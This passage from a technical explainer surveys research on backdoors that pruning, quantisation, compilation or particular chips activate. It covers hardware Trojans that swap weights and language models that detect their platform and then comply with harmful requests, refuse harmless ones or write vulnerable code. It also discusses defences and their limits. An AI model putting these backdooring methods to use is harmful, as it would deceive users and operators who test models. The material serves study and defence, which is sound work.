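The three methods rank weights similarly, so the researchers used Wanda's scores to predict which weights any of them would remove. They trained the malicious behaviour into the highest-scoring half of the weights, then hid it by retraining only the lowest-scoring 1% or 5%. Pruning a fifth or more of the model will probably remove nearly all of those retrained weights, even if the attacker's predictions are slightly off. In many tests, pruning removed more than 99% of them.

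The study covered five models with seven to nine billion parameters, namely Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, OLMo-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral. The table shows how often three of them misbehaved before pruning and after pruning with three of the seven settings tested. The percentages in the headings are the shares of weights removed.

| Behaviour and model | Before pruning | Magnitude, 20% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% |
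|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests: Qwen | 9.3% | 95.7% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| Complies with harmful requests: Llama | 2.0% | 92.3% | 36.0% | 92.3% |
| Complies with harmful requests: OLMo | 3.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 80.7% |
| Refuses harmless requests: Qwen | 1.1% | 93.9% | 67.8% | 98.4% |
| Refuses harmless requests: Llama | 0.5% | 95.5% | 78.3% | 97.3% |
| Refuses harmless requests: OLMo | 2.1% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
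| Mentions McDonald's: Qwen | 0.1% | 92.2% | 62.1% | 99.5% |
| Mentions McDonald's: Llama | 0.1% | 94.3% | 34.0% | 98.8% |
| Mentions McDonald's: OLMo | 0.9% | 61.5% | 53.2% | 96.6% |

The attack was least reliable with SparseGPT, probably because SparseGPT's adjustments disturb the planted behaviour. When SparseGPT removed two of every four weights in the regular pattern that hardware handles well, the attacked Llama complied with 19.3% of harmful requests. An ordinary Llama pruned the same way complied with 18.7%, so the attack added almost nothing. Pruning can weaken safety training even without an attack. When Wanda removed half the weights of an ordinary Qwen, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 7.7% to 22%.

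*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) demonstrated backdoors activated by pruning in image models and in text models. In one set of tests, removing 10% of the weights was enough to activate the backdoor reliably in most designs.

### Testing the model that will run

The most direct defence is to test the compressed model itself, which easily reveals behaviour that occurs often. For example, a user who sent 20 harmless requests to the 4-bit Llama in the earlier table would have more than a 99% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

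Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem. The 4-bit Llama that wrote insecure code scored 38.3% on a standard programming test, compared with 37.9% for the original model. The test checks only whether programs work, so testers have to look for security flaws specifically. A behaviour that needs a trigger phrase is even harder to find, because normal requests won't reveal it.

Testers also have to repeat the work for each format, because in Liu and Yan's experiments the format in which the attack worked best varied from model to model. A good result in one 4-bit format is therefore weak evidence about another. They recommend running the same inputs at full precision and in every planned format, and investigating any differences. Some will be harmless, since quantisation always changes a few answers. The test should also use the same kind of chip as the final product, because an attacker can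 make a model's behaviour depend on the chip.

Inspecting the weights is not enough to detect a malicious file. Liu and Yan compared several statistics of their malicious files with those of the clean originals, including how many weights were close to a rounding boundary. The figures matched to three or four significant digits.

### Noise, and why outliers defeat it

Adding a small random number to every weight before quantising pushes some weights over a rounding boundary. This can destroy the planted behaviour while leaving general ability intact. The 2024 study by Egashira and colleagues tested this on the Phi-2 model that wrote insecure code in 8-bit form:

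| Typical size of the noise | Code without tested vulnerabilities | Score on a programming test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The right amount of noise differs between models. Noise of 0.001 suited Phi-2 and one Qwen model, but it made Llama-3.1-8B noticeably less capable, and 0.0001 was enough for that model. A user who doesn't know what has been planted can measure how much capability the model has lost but can't tell whether the noise has worked.

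Noise gives little protection against planted outliers. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested it on models that misbehaved 68% of the time after quantisation, and noise of 0.001 only reduced this to 59%. In the earlier example, the outlier made the step size 2, so a weight of 0.3 rounds to zero with or without such a small change. QuantGuard, a defence that chooses more carefully whether to round each weight up or down, left the rate at 69% because it has to use the same distorted steps.

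Seo and colleagues' own method runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantised model, compares each layer's output with what the full-precision layer would produce from the same input, and stores a correction for the differences. The outlier attack succeeded 7% of the time with a small correction in each layer, and 0.3% of the time with the largest possible correction.

The small correction raised the average size of four quantised models from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. The large one raised it to 4.90 GiB, losing much of the memory that quantisation saved. Both corrections also worked well against three rounding-range attacks. The attack from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) had made a quantised Gemma model refuse every harmless request in the test. The large correction reduced the refusal rate to 0.22%.

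Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can correct only differences that show up on harmless prompts, and they didn't test it against attackers who design around this limit. A backdoor that activates only on a trigger phrase, like the one in *AGENTQ*, might therefore escape correction.

### Defences for pruned models

Wanda and SparseGPT use calibration data, normally ordinary text, to decide which weights matter. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* replaced this text with 512 harmful requests and suitable refusals to try to make pruning preserve safe behaviour. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, the attacked models complied with at most 3.7% of harmful requests, down from 36–89%, but with Wanda they still complied with 87–93%.

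The difference probably arises because Wanda uses the data only to rank weights, whereas SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the weights that remain. The protection reduced SparseGPT's average benchmark score by 3.6 percentage points. It also depends on choosing examples that match the planted behaviour, and a set of refusals would be a poor match for hidden advertising.

Restoring the deleted weights would work if the user knew which ones held the correction. When the researchers restored exactly those weights, the attacked Qwen pruned with Wanda complied with 14% of harmful requests instead of 93%. A real user would have to guess, by restoring the 5% of weights that score lowest in the published model. This reduced the rate only to 75%, because the attacker's retraining had changed the scores.

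Further training on general examples didn't remove the behaviour either. Adding safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero after five training steps, but again the user has to know what kind of behaviour to correct. Quantising the pruned model made little difference. After Wanda removed two of every four weights, the attacked Qwen complied with 77% of harmful requests before quantisation and 69% to 76% afterwards.

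### Compression by a trusted party

Users often download a GGUF file that a volunteer has already quantised. *Mind the Gap* assumes that this volunteer is honest and uses unmodified software. The attack still works, because correct quantisation activates the planted behaviour. A signature or checksum from the volunteer would show that nobody had altered the file after quantisation, but the file would already be malicious by then.

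A trusted party that compresses a model can also help by starting from weights obtained directly from a reputable developer, or by testing the compressed file before publishing it. One organisation could run these tests once for thousands of users, which would take much less work than each user running them. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues found no such checks on the popular model-sharing sites and urged sites of this kind to take on the role.

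None of these papers reports a case outside research. Liu and Yan say they don't claim that any public model is poisoned, and they chose not to release their malicious models. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because testing a model only at full precision would not reveal this behaviour. The opportunity for attackers is large. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 models in the GGUF formats that *Mind the Gap* attacked, and users had downloaded such models more than 100 million times.

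## Backdoors that depend on the chip

A user who tests the exact file they will run can still miss a backdoor, because the same file can behave differently on another chip. A malicious chip can alter a clean model as it runs. An attacker can also build a model that uses tiny rounding differences between untampered chips to misbehave on only some of them.

### A circuit that swaps weights as they arrive

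Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, added a hardware Trojan to a commercial FPGA accelerator, the deep learning processing unit (DPU) of Xilinx's Vitis AI. A chip's maker rarely knows which models its customers will run, so the researchers made the Trojan programmable. The attacker adds the Trojan circuit during design or manufacturing, without any replacement weights. Once the product is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of its model, works out which weights to change and loads the replacements into the circuit. In the paper's example of a car that recognises traffic signs, someone could load them in a workshop or through a software update.

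The DPU can't hold a whole model, so it reads the weights in portions from external memory into an on-chip buffer. The Trojan compares the address of each portion with a stored list. If an address matches, the Trojan replaces some of the weights in the buffer with the attacker's values. The arithmetic units then use the altered weights, while the copy in external memory remains correct. A checksum, a backdoor scan or a test on another machine therefore finds nothing wrong with the stored model. Unlike a Rowhammer flip, the swap works every time the model runs.

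### Why a few weights are enough

The circuit has to store every replacement weight, so the attacker wants as few as possible. A few are enough because the attacker also designs the trigger, a patterned square on the traffic sign. The researchers found the internal unit that the square's pixels influenced most and designed a pattern that pushes this unit to a very high value. They then changed only weights in the final layer, mostly those leading to the class they wanted.

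Suppose the unit's value is 0.1 for an ordinary stop sign and 20 for one with the trigger. If the attacker raises the weight from this unit to "right of way" by 0.5, the score for "right of way" rises by 0.05 for the ordinary sign and by 10 for the sign with the trigger. The researchers needed only 30 photographs of stop signs, which they took themselves, and no training data from the car's maker.

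Quantisation complicates the search. Changing the fewest possible weights usually means changing each one a lot, and one very large weight widens the rounding steps for all the others, as with the planted outliers described earlier. If the steps grow from 0.004 to 0.01, for example, the stored integer for a weight of 0.2 changes from 50 to 20. Most of the other integers would change too, so the Trojan would have to replace almost the whole layer.

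Warnecke and colleagues compared ways of penalising changes during the search. The table shows how many changes each method needed for a 90% success rate before quantisation, with a trigger covering 6.25% of the image.

| Search method | Weights changed before quantisation | Stored weights changed after quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, no penalty | 60 | 60 |
| Penalty on the number of changes | 2 | 43,739 |
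| Penalty on the total size of the changes | 7 | 7 |
| Penalty mainly on large changes | 12 | 12 |

The attack used the method that needed seven changes and ran on a Xilinx ZCU104 board. Quantisation weakened the backdoor, so it needed more changes, and its success rate levelled off at about 83% after 40 changes. With 30 changes, the accelerator classified 78.15% of the marked stop signs as "right of way". Its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, the same as for the quantised model without a backdoor. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no delay.

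The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that figure matches their share of the final layer, which has about 44,000 weights. Their share of the whole network is far smaller.

The attack worked on a commercial design, but the researchers played every role themselves. They loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. A chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden way to receive the weights, and the attacker would still have to reach each device.

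### Counters and split backdoors

Later Trojans need less access to the finished product. *FINN-Tro* describes a Trojan that compromised design software inserts while converting a model into an FPGA circuit. The Trojan activates after the accelerator has processed a set number of images, so it needs no trigger in the image itself. On a PYNQ-Z1 board, the most damaging version activated at the fifth image and forced every later answer to the same class. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on small photographs. Both results are about what random guessing would achieve.

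The design software's check missed the Trojan because it tests a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. Testing a few more images without a reset would reveal this version, but an attacker could set the Trojan to start after a million images.

In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split the backdoor between the model and the chip. They edited one to three internal units of an image classifier so that a small square in the picture produces unusually high values there. On a normal chip, the edited model misclassified at most 0.6% of images with the square as the attacker's class. On the malicious chip, a small circuit checks a few bits of those values and raises the score of the attacker's class when they are high. The version with one edited unit then succeeded 100% of the time on four image datasets. A scanner can examine every weight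 in this model without finding a path from the square to the wrong answer, because part of the path is in the chip.

A language model has to write a coherent reply, so raising one score isn't enough. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) therefore put the malicious behaviour in the model's weights and the circuit that activates it in the chip. The circuit compares up to eight pairs of the model's internal values. If every comparison gives the result expected for the trigger word, the circuit briefly overwrites a few other values with constants that normal text is very unlikely to produce. Those constants cause the edited weights to produce the attacker's reply. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when the prompt contained the trigger.

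| Model | Attacker's goal | Without the Trojan | With the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuse harmless requests | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Comply with harmful requests | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuse harmless requests | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Comply with harmful requests | 0.0% | 82.0% |

The trigger can also be a word the model writes. An accelerator's control signals differ between reading a prompt and writing a reply, so the circuit can ignore the word in prompts. If a user asks the model to recommend an AI assistant, the attack might begin when the reply mentions OpenAI. This version made the two models refuse in at least 99.7% of such cases, and a filter on prompts would not catch it. However, Qwen also refused about seven percentage points more ordinary requests than before, which an operator might notice.

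The published overhead of this Trojan is four lookup tables (the basic logic elements of an FPGA) in a design with 233,000. Comparing even one pair of 32-bit numbers normally takes more than four, so the design software probably saved some elsewhere. The researchers measured the overhead in a design for a toy model with about 260,000 parameters and report no test on a physical board. HAMLOCK's overhead, as low as 0.01% of area and power, also comes from design software. Of these Trojans, only those in *Evil from Within* and *FINN-Tro* have run on real hardware.

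### Looking for a malicious circuit

The usual way to find a hardware Trojan is to compare the chip with one known to be clean, but no clean chip exists if the designer added the Trojan. An inspector could photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct its circuit, and search the unfamiliar design for a malicious part. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice. Even a government with the equipment could inspect only a few samples.

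Testing the circuit with random inputs takes less effort but is unlikely to produce the trigger. The language-model Trojan never activated in simulations with 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs. Some tools look for wires that rarely change, since Trojans often contain them, but each of this circuit's comparisons changes its result on about half of all inputs. *HAMLOCK* also argues that normal variation between chips would hide the extra power use, but doesn't test this with measurements.

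Tests of the complete product can find some backdoors. One published detector, BEAT, caught 93% to 97% of triggered prompts when the language-model Trojan changed the reply from its first word. When the attacker delayed the change by 32 tokens, BEAT caught at most 12%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

An operator can also run the same quantised model on a trusted machine and compare the answers. This comparison would soon reveal a Trojan like the one in *FINN-Tro*, which corrupts most answers once it starts, but it would reveal the stop-sign Trojan only if the test images included the trigger. Repeating one request in a hundred would add about 1% to the computation.

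Shuffling the weights before sending them to the accelerator would stop the stop-sign Trojan, which finds its target weights by position. It would not reveal the Trojan, and Warnecke and colleagues didn't measure the overhead of shuffling.

The remaining defence is a trusted supply chain. This requires design files that are either public or strictly controlled, checks on design software and licensed circuit blocks, and a trusted factory, because a manufacturer could add a Trojan to a clean design. These measures are expensive, and researchers have not widely observed the attack on AI accelerators outside the laboratory, so they make most sense for military and other safety-critical systems.

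### Why honest chips give different answers

Comparing answers between machines also produces false alarms, because honest chips don't always calculate exactly the same result. With only ten fraction bits, 16-bit floating point can represent just the even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 should give 2,049, which the format can't store, and rounding returns it to 2,048. The order of the additions therefore matters:

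(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

A GPU splits a long sum among many arithmetic units and then combines their partial results. Different GPUs use different routines, which split the sum in different ways and can give slightly different answers. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose exact answer is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 calculated 0.99999994 and an H100 calculated 0.99999905. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that results also differ because the matrix units in different NVIDIA generations round their intermediate sums differently, in ways the company has not officially documented.

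Differences this small rarely change how a model classifies an image. They matter more in a language model's long answers, where one changed token can alter the rest. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to a summary by Cooper and colleagues, accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% when the model ran in a 16-bit format, even though it always chose the most likely next token.

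### Moving a decision to the edge

Suppose a model answers "cat" if a sum is above 2,048 and "dog" otherwise. With the three numbers above, a chip that adds from left to right answers "dog", and one that adds the ones first answers "cat". Both chips would answer "cat" for an image with a sum of 2,600. An attacker therefore has to bring the sum for a chosen image very close to the threshold, then find a version of the model in which rounding changes the answer on only one chip.

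Möller and colleagues alternated between two steps. First, they trained the model on one GPU until its two highest scores for the chosen image were almost equal, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. Then they searched for a version of the model that gave different answers on two GPUs. Ordinary training can't do this because rounding errors give it no gradient to follow, so they made 256 slightly different copies of the model and ran them on both GPUs. Half of the copies had reordered weights, which changes the order of the additions but not the exact mathematical result. The other half each had five flipped bits. If no copy gave two different answers, they repeated both steps, up to six times.

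They tested three ImageNet classifiers on five GPU set-ups, including an A100 partitioned with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature. For each pair of GPUs, they tried 100 randomly chosen images, one at a time. The table gives each GPU's average success rate when paired with the other four, using 32-bit floating-point models.

| GPU | Generation | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
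|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| A100 | Ampere | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A100, partitioned | Ampere | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A40 | Ampere | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | Turing | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The two figures are 75% because ResNet-18 produced identical bits on the whole A100 and the partitioned one, so the attack always failed for that pair and always worked for the other three. The other two networks' outputs differed between a whole and a partitioned A100, so changing how a GPU is divided can be enough to activate a backdoor.

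The attack was even more reliable in two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, where every average not affected by the identical pair was at least 99.75%. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The researchers could also make a model fail on one GPU and stay correct on all the others. This worked for 64% to 93% of images on the Vision Transformer and at least 90% on the other two networks.

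### What this attacker has to know

The attacker must choose the image in advance and know which chips the victim uses. Hiding several images in one model is harder, because each needs its own adjustment. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but larger sets made the attack ineffective.

The chosen image also has to reach the model almost unchanged. The backdoors survived random changes of up to about 1,000 times the smallest step the number format can represent, but success fell quickly beyond that. For a value near 1 in 32-bit format, 1,000 steps is about 0.0001, while a single brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph is about 0.004. A new photograph of the same scene would therefore probably not trigger the backdoor. The attack suits someone who can submit an exact file, such as a document or a profile picture.

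The researchers also created all their backdoors with a batch size of one, whereas busy servers usually batch requests, which can change the rounding.

### A language model that recognises its platform

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) removed the need to choose inputs in advance. They trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to detect from rounding differences which kind of machine it was running on. The first eight layers keep their original weights, and the rounding differences there form a faint fingerprint of the platform. They trained the next six layers to amplify that fingerprint at the marker where the model's reply begins, and the remaining layers to behave differently depending on the platform detected.

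The platforms in the study included NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba. In one test, the model was three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform as on another, given the same prompts. Its scores on two general benchmarks were similar across platforms, so those scores would not reveal the backdoor. The attacker needs access to the target platform during training, which is easy to get if the victim rents a common cloud machine. These experiments also used a batch size of one.

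Compiling a model can trigger a backdoor in a similar way. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave normally before compilation but contain a working backdoor afterwards, because the compiler slightly changes the model's numerical results. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in tests with six models and three compilers.

### Testing on the right machine, and disturbing the model

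Testing on the deployment hardware is the natural defence against *FloatDoor*, because the backdoor can affect any coding request. The tester should check the generated code for security flaws, as with quantised models, and use the same compiled model, GPU partitioning and batch size as the final service. Such testing is much less useful against the image backdoors, because it would have to include the one image that the attacker chose.

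Changing the model works better against those backdoors. When Möller and colleagues trained the models for one more step on 256 clean images, only 6% of the backdoors still worked in the Vision Transformer, 0.3% in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNetV2-S. This step takes almost no computation and moves the chosen image away from the threshold. Small random changes to the weights would probably do the same, but the researchers didn't test them.

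The other changes they tried were less reliable:

- **Noise in the input** works if it is large enough, but the operator has to check that it doesn't reduce accuracy.
- **Another batch size** left some backdoors working almost every time and stopped others completely, depending on the network and the pair of GPUs.
- **Lower precision**, where the GPU runs a 32-bit model partly in 16 bits, left about 25% of the backdoors working in the Vision Transformer, 20% in EfficientNetV2-S and 10% in ResNet-18.

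A more fundamental defence is to make every chip round the same way. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix routines in which the order of the additions depends only on the size of the calculation, and which use only operations whose rounding an international standard defines exactly. In seven test cases, the results were identical to the last bit on an A100, an L40S and an H100. An earlier method, LayerCast, reduces the differences by calculating in 32 bits, but its results did not match exactly across all three GPUs in any of the seven cases.

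The new routines ran language models 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. They don't use the GPU's fast matrix units, so they are probably slower than ordinary 16-bit inference. They also leave some parts of the model unprotected, including the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Möller and colleagues found that very small differences in a few layers can be enough for a backdoor, so a complete defence would have to cover those parts too.
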